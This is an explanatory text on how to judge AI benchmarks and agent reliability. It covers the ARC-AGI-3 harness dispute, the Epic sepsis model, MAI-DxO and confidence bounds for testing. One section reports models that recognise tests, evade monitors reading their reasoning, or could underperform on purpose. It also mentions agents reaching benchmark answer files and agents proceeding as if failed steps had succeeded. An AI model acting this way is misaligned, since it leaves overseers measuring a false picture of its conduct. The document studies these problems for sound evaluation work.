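The scoring rule can also reward the wrong thing. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a check of ten benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions. In one of them, an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline booking tasks. On another set of tasks, agents' success rates varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model played the customer.

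Sellers may offer agreement between judges as evidence of sound scoring, but a raw percentage can mislead. If two judges each pass 90 percent of answers at random, they will agree 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Statisticians therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance. Judges who agree on 85 percent of such answers have achieved only

(0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17

of the possible improvement over chance. Caban looked at 55 papers on testing agents and found that 26 reported no figure of this kind. He picked the papers to illustrate common faults, so the share in the whole field could be lower.

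### The test set-up

The software around a model, which engineers call a harness, controls what the model can remember, which tools it can use and how long it can work. The harness can greatly change the model's score.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things, and people can solve all the games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. The model scored 70.3 percent on the standard set-up and 100 percent with an adapted one. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) also reports the 100 percent score.

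ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains the two set-ups in its account of the previous model, which scored 62.7 percent on the standard one and 99.9 percent on the adapted one. The standard set-up gives every company's model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The adapted set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. On the standard set-up, the earlier model's score rose from 17.5 percent at low effort to 62.7 percent at maximum effort, whereas on the adapted one it never fell below 96 percent.

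OpenAI had already objected to the standard set-up when an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 percent with it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the company argued that a benchmark always measures the surrounding technology along with the model. ARC Prize replied that a common set-up keeps comparisons fair. Both are right. Choosing between companies' models requires a common set-up, but to predict what a finished product will do, the model has to be tested in the set-up that the product uses.

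A buyer should therefore get the test set-up in writing along with the score. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, states that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". A customer whose software discards the model's reasoning after every step should expect a score closer to the lower figure.

### Models that can recognise a test

A test score predicts a model's behaviour in use only if the model behaves the same way in the test. A language model may respond differently when there are signs that it is being tested, such as an artificial-looking task or an unusually easy opportunity to misbehave.

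Suppose a model takes an improper action in 1 percent of the tasks it recognises as tests and in 5 percent of all others. If it recognises 80 percent of the test tasks, the testers will measure

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%

while the rate in real work is 5 percent. Adding more test tasks of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing that it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A good result on a test of conduct could therefore reflect either the model's usual behaviour or its response to being tested, though these signs don't show that it behaves worse when untested. The problem is smaller for tests of ability, because recognising a mathematics exam doesn't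 help a model solve the problems, although a model could deliberately do worse.

One remedy is to build tests from real work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misbehaviour from simulated deployment, based on the company's internal use of its coding tool.

### The Epic sepsis model

Even a careful test on real data may not predict how well a model will work in use, as hundreds of American hospitals found with one that predicts sepsis. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic had developed it on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems.

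Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model at the University of Michigan's hospitals. They took 38,455 hospitalisations from December 2018 to October 2019 and identified sepsis with criteria based on official surveillance definitions and diagnostic codes. The AUC was 0.63. With the alert threshold at a score of 6, the published figures give these results:

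| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases, and only 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It found 843 cases, a little under twice the roughly 460 that choosing the same number of patients at random would have found. Doctors had already noticed most of these 843 patients, and only 183 had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would therefore have had to check 38 flagged patients for each one the doctors were late to treat.

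The two AUC figures differ mainly because the two groups defined sepsis differently. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic used billing codes to identify sepsis cases and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Such an order suggests that a doctor already suspects infection, so the model could score well by relying on doctors' judgment. The Michigan team excluded scores from after a clinician had acted, when a warning would have been no use.

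Epic disputed the findings. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients. Later studies showed that the model's performance also depends heavily on the hospital. Independent estimates of the AUC have ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

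Epic says it began work on a replacement in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared. It released version 2 in 2022, with an international consensus definition of sepsis and an option to tune the model to each hospital's records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's figures, and version 2 beat version 1 at every site.

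The better model still needs local testing. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed one of 37. Of the patients flagged at such thresholds, 13 to 26 percent had sepsis. Staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within the next 12 hours.

The 60 percent figure also excludes some patients. The model cannot give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients whose sepsis had begun by then and who had no count available. These patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model catches 60 percent of the remaining 70 percent, it catches only 42 percent of the total.

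By August 2025, version 2 was running in 731 hospitals, but more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original. The new validation did not measure whether the alerts reduce deaths, which is why hospitals buy the model.

### Reading a current result: MAI-DxO

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* on MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates several language models to imitate a panel of doctors. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system reached the right diagnosis 83 percent of the time and the physicians 36 percent. On more typical emergency cases the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

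In the new study, the physicians had reference materials for the hard cases, which answers part of a criticism of the previous version. In 2025 the system scored 85.5 percent on 304 of the journal's cases, against about 20 percent for 21 physicians. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that those physicians had worked without the textbooks and colleagues doctors normally consult, and that 21 were too few for broad conclusions. The system's lead on hard cases is smaller in the new study but still very large, so a lack of textbooks cannot explain most of the earlier lead. A hospital should still ask whether the physicians could consult colleagues. The system was also well ahead on the typical cases, which matter more to a hospital than the hard ones.

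The study shows that MAI-DxO diagnoses simulated cases of these kinds better than generalist physicians do. A hospital would still need to know several things about how it would use the system.

Journal cases are public and may have been in the models' training data, so an evaluator should ask how the system does on cases published after that data ends. The evaluator should also ask how the simulation handles tests the original doctors never ordered, since the record has no results for them. Real patients forget symptoms, contradict themselves and arrive before anyone knows whether they are ill. A system that is good at finding rare diseases might order too many tests for people with a cold.

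An accuracy of 80 percent also means a wrong diagnosis in one typical case in five. A hospital needs to know which cases those are, since mistaking one virus for another does far less harm than missing a heart attack. Doctors would also normally use the system rather than compete with it. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes measuring how much better people do with a system than without it. A hospital would therefore need to compare doctors who have MAI-DxO with doctors who don't. The gain could be smaller than the gap between 80 and 47 percent if doctors reject good advice, and the system could do harm if they accept bad advice.

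Tests on actual patient records answer some of these points. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes another study in *Science*, in which an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors on a range of tasks. Some tasks used the records of patients already treated in an emergency department. Such records are messier than a journal's write-up, so the result makes it less likely that MAI-DxO's lead comes only from tidy cases. However, the study tested a different system, and its answers did not affect the patients' care. A hospital could go further by running MAI-DxO alongside its doctors for a few months, without showing them its answers, and comparing both with the final diagnoses.

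### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks are cheaper than trials in use. ARC Prize's best standard run of GPT-6 Astra cost about $26,000 and put no one at risk. A team can also run the same items again after every update. Because every model is tested on the same items, benchmarks also make it possible to compare products whose makers would otherwise each choose a flattering test. In the sepsis studies, Wong, Currey and colleagues could likewise show that version 2 was better than version 1 because they scored both on the same patients.

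Rising scores have also accompanied real gains. The winning score in the annual competition on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles, rose from 24 percent in 2025 to 91 percent in 2026. The organisers keep the test puzzles private, so the entrants could not have memorised them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on the top tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and the model had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. Someone who dismissed mathematics scores as memorisation would not have predicted those solutions.

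A benchmark is saturated when every leading model does well on it, so that it can no longer separate them. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found 29 to be highly saturated. They still consider benchmark scores useful evidence, provided the reader considers how the testers obtained them.

A poor score is often more informative to a buyer than a good one. If a detector for a hospital shuttle misses 10 percent of the pedestrians in a benchmark of clear daytime encounters, it is very unlikely to meet the hospital's target of one miss per 10,000 pedestrians behind a fence. The hospital can reject it without testing it on the road.

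## Testing behaviour under the conditions of use

Benchmark scores can rule out a detector, but the hospital has to test one on its own campus, with its own visitors, to learn whether it is good enough. The same applies to agents. Suppose the hospital also wants an agent that reads patients' messages and books or changes their appointments in a database.

The team first decides what counts as a failure. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a claim of reliability is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. The definition should cover how the system does the task as well as the result, so that an agent fails if it books the right appointment but opens another patient's record in the process.

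### Covering the operating conditions

The team then lists the conditions that might matter, such as light, rain, the kind of pedestrian and where they step out, and tests them in combination. Suppose the shuttle's detector misses 13 pedestrians in 5,000 test encounters, or 0.26 percent:

| | Overcast | Low sun |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | 4 missed of 4,000 (0.1%) | 2 missed of 800 (0.25%) |
| In a wheelchair | 1 missed of 160 (0.6%) | 6 missed of 40 (15%) |

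The detector misses about one wheelchair user in seven when the sun is low. This would not be visible in a breakdown by light alone, which would show a miss rate of about 1 percent in low sun, or in a breakdown by pedestrian type alone, which would show 3.5 percent for wheelchair users. Forty encounters are too few for a precise figure, but the team can use them to decide where to test next.

Differences this large also occur in real products. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents on 507 simulated tasks in customer service and office support. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 32 percent of attempts overall, but 69 percent in retail and 8 percent in car insurance. The newer Claude Opus 5 varied less, though its success rate still ranged from 50 percent on travel bookings to 81 percent in retail.

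The team should set a minimum result for each group before the first run, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the results. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends such minimums for agents in finance and keeps the measures separate instead of combining them into one score.

### Rare and dangerous cases

A random sample of campus traffic would contain few of the encounters most likely to kill someone, so the team has to stage them. Suppose it runs 1,000 ordinary encounters and 1,000 in which a person steps out from behind a parked van. The detector misses 1 of the first group and 50 of the second. Pooling them gives a miss rate of 2.55 percent, which describes no real place. If people step out from behind vans in 1 percent of encounters on the campus, the expected rate in use is

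0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5% ≈ 0.15%

and a third of all misses come from that 1 percent of encounters. The team needs the separate rates to see this. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) likewise advises against averaging stress tests with ordinary ones.

### What simulation adds

In a simulator, the team can send a pedestrian out from behind the van thousands of times, changing the speed, clothing and timing, without endangering anyone. The team can also repeat a failure exactly while looking for its cause.

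For an agent, the simulator is a copy of the database and a second language model that plays the customer. Li and colleagues reset the database before every attempt and afterwards checked its final state for missing, wrong or extra changes. Many failed attempts had ended cleanly after apparently valid actions, so a tester who read only the agent's closing message could have marked them as successful.

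Simulated customers tend to be easier for an agent to handle than real ones. In Li and colleagues' tests, they were cooperative, kept to one goal and supplied facts when the agent asked, whereas real patients change their minds and give the wrong date of birth.

The answer key may also be wrong, or the agent may be able to find it. In τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark, 24 of the 50 airline tasks contained errors. Princeton University researchers discovered that agents taking GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, could open a file containing the correct answer or look it up on a website. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes how the researchers blocked access to both.

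The team can check a simulator by staging some of its scenarios on a closed road and comparing the results case by case. Suppose the detector misses 10 of 200 encounters on the road and 10 of the same 200 in simulation. The totals agree, but if the detector misses only one encounter in both settings, the simulator does not reliably show which situations are dangerous.

### Consistency

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which first appeared in February 2026, the Princeton researchers Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They divided these into 12 metrics and applied them to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents made five attempts at each of 165 GAIA questions and each of the 26 τ-bench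 airline tasks without known errors.

Repeated attempts matter because an agent can succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time. If an agent succeeds on 90 percent of independent attempts, the chance that it succeeds eight times out of eight is

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

An overall success rate does not show whether failures are spread out like this or confined to certain tasks. Rabanser and colleagues therefore calculate

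outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. Take two agents with 50 percent accuracy. One always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the others, so p is 1 or 0, every task scores 1, and its consistency is 1. The other succeeds half the time on every task, so p is 0.5 throughout and its consistency is 0. The hospital could use the first agent by giving it only the tasks it always completes, whereas it could not rely on the second for anything.

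With only five attempts per task, chance raises the scores somewhat. An agent with a 50% chance of succeeding on each attempt would average 0.2, because five attempts can't split evenly and sometimes all succeed or all fail.

The 15 agents scored between 0.55 and 0.87 for consistency. The least accurate, which succeeded on 16.7 percent of tasks, scored 0.80. An agent can be consistent by failing at the same tasks every time, so this measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

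Li and colleagues tested newer models and ran every task 20 times:

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Tasks that succeeded all 20 times |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 11.8% |

If Claude Opus 5 had the same 66.5 percent chance on every task, it would succeed 20 times in a row on about one task in 3,500. It did so on nearly half, so its failures are concentrated in particular tasks. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same success rate, yet a business could safely leave more than twice as many tasks to GPT-6 Astra. On 17 engineering-simulation tasks in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), the highest rate of success in all three attempts was 78.8 percent, again from Claude Opus 5.

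### Robustness

In fault injection, testers break something on purpose and see how the system copes. On the shuttle, they might spray the camera lens, drop every third image or delay the radar signal, then time how long the shuttle takes to reach a safe state. For an agent, they make its tools time out or return errors. Rabanser and colleagues compare accuracy with and without the faults:

fault robustness = accuracy with faults / accuracy without faults, capped at 1

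An agent whose accuracy falls from 80 to 72 percent scores 0.9, while one that gets 20 percent right in both cases scores 1, so this measure too has to be reported alongside accuracy.

Ten of the 15 agents scored 0.98 or higher, and the lowest scored 0.81. The test may have been mild, however. It triggered a fault on 20 percent of tool calls, but in the published pseudocode the software around the tool then retries up to three times, with a 30, 50 and 70 percent chance of recovery. The fault gets through to the agent only when all three retries fail:

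0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1 percent of calls

An agent that makes ten calls would therefore meet a fault on about one task in five. Li and colleagues found a bigger problem when they classified failed attempts by their main symptom. In 80 percent of them, on average across models, the agent had not recovered from a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful search, and sometimes it had carried on as if the step had worked. In its tests, a hospital should make faults last long enough that the agent has to deal with them.

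Agents should also cope with changes that make no difference to the task. Rabanser and colleagues changed date formats and the names of data fields, which most agents handled well. They also reworded each instruction in five ways, adding typos and abbreviations like those in real messages. Results varied more between models on this test, and accuracy fell to between 76 and 96 percent of its original level. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compares the share of questions a model answers correctly in one wording with the share it answers correctly in every wording. The gap is smaller for stronger models but rarely disappears. Testers of pedestrian detectors should similarly vary what the pedestrian wears, because reflective strips caused the Honda and the Mazda to fail.

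### Predictability

A hospital can manage an agent that makes errors if staff know which answers to check, so testers should record the agent's confidence with every result. Rabanser and colleagues had each agent rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after it finished a task, and scored the ratings in three ways.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual success. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80 percent of the tasks it rates at 80. But an agent could achieve this by giving every task the same rating, which would not help anyone choose what to check. Discrimination is the AUC, the measure used for the sepsis model, applied to the ratings: 0.5 means that they separate successes from failures no better than chance. The Brier score combines the two:

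Brier score = 1 − average of (c − y)²

Here c is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. In the usual version a lower score is better, but Rabanser and colleagues subtract the score from 1 so that higher is better. A correct answer given with 90 percent confidence scores 1 − 0.1² = 0.99, while a wrong answer given with the same confidence scores 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

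Calibration has improved considerably in recent models, but discrimination has not improved as much. The most accurate agent succeeded on 80 percent of tasks and had a Brier score of 0.81. It would have done better, scoring 0.84, if it had reported 80 percent confidence every time. Its discrimination was 0.54, so its confidence ratings were little better than chance for deciding which answers a person should review. The agents reported these ratings themselves. Other ways of estimating confidence might do better, but many need access to a model's internals that customers do not have.

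### Knowing when to abstain

A system that can tell when it is likely to be wrong can decline to answer. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds 90 percent.

Accuracy alone does not show how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two older models on a set of factual questions. The first answered 24 percent correctly and the second 22 percent. But the first almost never declined and got 75 percent wrong, while the second declined 52 percent and got 26 percent wrong.

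*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that penalises wrong guesses, since most benchmarks reward guessing over declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, the firm that runs it, updated the questions in October 2026, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives their number as 3,000. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) defines what it calls the hallucination rate:

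rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This formula leaves out questions the model answered correctly, so the rate shows how often the model gave a wrong answer when it did not have the right one, not what share of its answers were wrong. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis reported rates of 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. In November, it reported 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

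To see what these rates mean for a user, suppose all three models answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and gave no partial answers:

| Model | Rate | Wrong answers | Questions declined | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 236 | 164 | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 200 | 200 | 25% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 16 | 384 | 3% |

The models differ in accuracy, and a more accurate model has fewer questions left to guess on. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score (roughly the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) on the benchmark. It got 79 percent right and had a net score of 67, so it gave wrong answers to about 12 percent of the questions. Dividing that by the 21 percent it did not get right gives a rate of 57 percent, nearly as high as GPT-6.2 Astra's. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero but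 no right answers. A buyer therefore needs both the accuracy and the rate, and should then measure them on questions from the intended use.

Agents must also recognise when to stop or divert their work. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) includes analytical tasks in which the right decision is to proceed, stop or divert. On the tasks that called for diverting, 11 of 13 agents got no task right on all three attempts, and the best agent did so on only 11 percent of them. GPT-6 Astra did better on the tasks that called for stopping, where it got every task it solved at least once right on all three attempts.

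### Safety

Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" narrowly to mean how often an agent breaks a rule and how much harm that could do. The rules for the airline agents included checking a customer's identity and refunding the correct amount. A language model checked the record of each attempt for violations and rated their severity as low (weighted 0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1).

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

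The agents scored between 0.77 and 1.00. Recent models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

The researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well on 99 percent of tasks and does severe harm on the other 1 percent has a safety score of 0.99, which would raise its overall average. But the safety score can also hide severe harm, because an agent that commits a minor violation on 4 percent of tasks gets the same 0.99 (0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01 × 1). A hospital should therefore count severe violations separately, set a limit on them, and have people check a sample of the ratings, because nobody has fully established how reliable the judging model is, as noted in an open review of the preprint on PREreview.

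### Does reliability lag behind capability?

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. It ranges from 0.69 to 0.87 across the 15 agents, while accuracy ranges from 16.7 to 80 percent. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in capability brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA.

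Accuracy and overall reliability rise together across the agents in Princeton's table, with a correlation of about 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. How far reliability lags also depends on how one measures progress. The most accurate agent has about three-quarters fewer failures than the least accurate one, and its reliability score falls short of 1 by about half as much (0.15 against 0.31). By this comparison, reliability improved more slowly than accuracy, but the improvement was not small.

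The gap in overall reliability between the top-ranked and bottom-ranked agents also depends on the weights. It is 0.18, but it shrinks to 0.06 without predictability and grows to about 0.24 if predictability counts for half. The PREreview critique objects that equal weights suit few applications and that correlated measures may count the same property twice. The Brier score does overlap with accuracy, since an agent that always claims to be certain has a Brier score equal to its accuracy. Part of the measured gain in reliability is therefore a gain in accuracy counted again, which supports the researchers' claim of a lag.

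An error in the preprint shows how sensitive the results are to the formulas. The original measure of consistency gave a score of 0 to every task with mixed results, even one with four successes in five attempts. Consistency ranged from 30 to 75 percent in the preprint and from 55 to 87 percent in the final version, though Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan had also added newer models and fixed the leaks in GAIA. But *New Paper* reports that they chose their metrics before running the experiments, so they could not have picked the ones that showed the slowest progress.

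*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a more favourable picture. It looked at tasks that a model had solved in at least two attempts, and found that newer models solved such tasks more consistently than older ones on five of six benchmarks. However, a model could submit many answers within one attempt, and in many runs the testers told it whether each answer was right, which is help that an appointment agent does not get.

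Li and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with a general lag in consistency. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra, the share of successful attempts rose by 12 percentage points, while the share of tasks completed on all 20 attempts rose by 35 points. Consistency improved faster than accuracy between these two models, although at least one recent model, Kimi-K3, has not made the same gain.

In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported guessing rates of 86 percent for GPT-5.5 and 36 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. The later figures of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 suggest that OpenAI's models now guess less and Anthropic's guess more. The comparison is rough because the October update removed questions that had become too easy.

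Consistency also depends on the setting. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compares the share of tasks a model solves at least once in four attempts with the share it solves every time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the gap was 9 percentage points on one version of the tasks and 27 on a harder version. A gap in one setting therefore does not establish a gap in every setting, and a model that is consistent in a vendor's demonstration may not be consistent in a hospital.

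Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the distinction would stop mattering if accuracy became high enough. For unsupervised, high-stakes work, they put that level at 99.9 to 99.999 percent. An appointment agent handling 1,000 requests a day would then fail between once a day and once every 100 days. Until an agent reaches that level, the hospital can have staff approve each change before it takes effect, so that an inconsistent agent takes up their time but can't cancel an appointment by itself.

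## Calculating how much testing a reliability claim needs

Suppose the shuttle's detector finds everyone in 10,000 test encounters. Its true miss rate could be zero, or it could be low enough that the detector missed no one by luck. The team can calculate how high the true rate could plausibly be.

### Tests without a failure

If the detector misses a fraction p of pedestrians, it finds any one of them with probability 1 − p. When the encounters are independent, it finds n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually want 95 percent confidence, so they look for the values of p that would make a clean run unlikely:

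(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so

n ≈ 3 / p

If a system has no failures in n tests, the upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. This is the highest failure rate still compatible with the results. After 10,000 encounters without a failure, the bound is 0.03 percent, so a system that made a million such decisions a day could still miss 300 people a day.

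The 95 percent confidence level means that a detector with a miss rate above the bound would fail at least once in 95 percent or more of such test runs. It is not the probability that this particular detector's miss rate is below the bound, which would depend on what the team had reason to believe about the detector before the test.

For the hospital's shuttle, the rule gives very different answers depending on the rest of the design:

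| Design | Tolerable miss rate | Encounters needed without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 1 in 20 million | 60 million |
| With an independent radar brake | 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 |
| With a fence | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| With both | 1 in 100 | 300 |

Five shuttles that together meet 100 people a day would take more than 1,600 years to record 60 million encounters, whereas the team could stage 300 encounters in a few days.

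A detector that just meets its target error rate has only a 5 percent chance of passing the test, which allows no errors. A detector with a tenth of that error rate has a 74 percent chance. Developers therefore need to aim for an error rate well below the one they hope to demonstrate.

### Tests with failures

When a test includes failures, the team can calculate an exact binomial interval, also called a Clopper–Pearson interval. To find its upper end for k failures in n tests, they raise p until the probability of k or fewer failures falls to 2.5 percent:

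Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025, summing from i = 0 to k

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n tests fail. The lower end is the value of p at which the probability of k or more failures is 2.5 percent.

In the earlier example, the detector missed 6 of 40 wheelchair users in low sun, or 15 percent. The exact interval runs from 6 to 30 percent. For all 5,000 encounters, which included 13 misses, it runs from 0.14 to 0.44 percent.

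A team that cares only about the upper end of the interval can put the whole 5 percent there. The 3 in the zero-failure rule then becomes 4.7 after one failure, 6.3 after two and 17 after ten. To show a miss rate below one in 10,000, the team needs 30,000 encounters with no misses or about 47,000 with one. It has to choose between these plans in advance. If it plans to stop at 30,000 when there are no misses and continue to 47,000 otherwise, a bad detector gets two chances to pass, and the real confidence is below 95 percent.

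### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

Aviation's target for catastrophic failures is one per billion hours. By the zero-failure rule, an aircraft would have to fly for about three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without such a failure to show that it meets this target. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years.

In separate 1993 papers, the NASA engineers Ricky Butler and George Finelli and the researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made the classic argument that testing alone cannot establish reliability this high. Running several versions of the software side by side does not solve the problem, because showing that they fail independently takes just as much testing.

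Littlewood and Strigini also pointed out how little a clean record says about the future. Suppose an observer starts out treating every failure rate as equally likely and then sees t hours without a failure. The probability that the system will survive another s hours is

t / (t + s)

When s equals t, this probability is one half, so a system that has run for ten years without failing has only an even chance of lasting another ten, unless the observer has other evidence about it.

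Road deaths are also rare enough to cause this difficulty. In 2013, US drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated in 2016 that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving nonstop at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To show a 20 percent improvement, RAND's method requires about five billion miles.

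### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference takes into account what engineers knew before the test, which the zero-failure rule ignores. It starts with a prior, which gives a probability for each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results to produce a posterior. But nobody can justify a probability for every possible rate. When a test produces few failures or none, the parts of the prior that the assessor made up can determine the answer.

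Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, ask the assessor for much less. Their partial prior consists of two statements:

- With probability θ, the rate of deaths per mile is no higher than an engineering goal, ε.
- The rate is certainly no lower than a floor, which they set at 10⁻¹⁵, since a tyre can burst however good the software is.

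Infinitely many complete priors fit these statements. The method uses the one that gives the least confidence that the true rate is at most p, which is the claim the assessor wants to make.

Zhao and colleagues prove that this worst-case prior puts all the probability on two rates. If the test had no deaths, the prior gives probability θ to ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal, and 1 − θ to a rate just above p. A car slightly worse than the claim is the hardest bad car to detect, because a much worse one would probably have killed someone during the test.

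After n miles without a death, the confidence that the rate is at most p is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose p is the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and the goal is a car 100 times safer. The assessor is 90 percent confident before the road test that the car meets the goal. A car that just meets it has a 99.3 percent chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, while a car just worse than a human has a 47 percent chance. The posterior confidence is

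0.9 × 0.993 / (0.9 × 0.993 + 0.1 × 0.47) ≈ 0.95

So 69 million miles are enough, a quarter of RAND's figure. With 10 percent prior confidence in the goal, the same claim requires 476 million miles. With 50 percent, the formula gives 273 million, very close to what RAND calculated without a prior.

The method can't support a claim stricter than the goal ε, however far the cars drive, because the assessor has stated no confidence in any lower failure rate. It is most useful for moderate targets. For an inspection robot that must fail less than once in 1,000 miles, Zhao and colleagues find that fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles are enough if the assessor is 90 percent confident that the robot meets a goal ten times stricter.

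### What could justify the prior

Starting with 90% confidence that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver reduces the testing needed by about 200 million miles, so a regulator should ask what that confidence is based on. Zhao and colleagues suggest simulation, experience with similar projects, and above all a safety subsystem that does not use machine learning. Engineers can use conventional methods to check a simple system that stops the car.

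Each kind of evidence has gaps. A simulator may leave out the situations that kill people, and a backup may fail in the same situations as the main system. Zhao and colleagues themselves say that justifying priors strong enough for the level of safety people now want from driverless cars is an unsolved problem.

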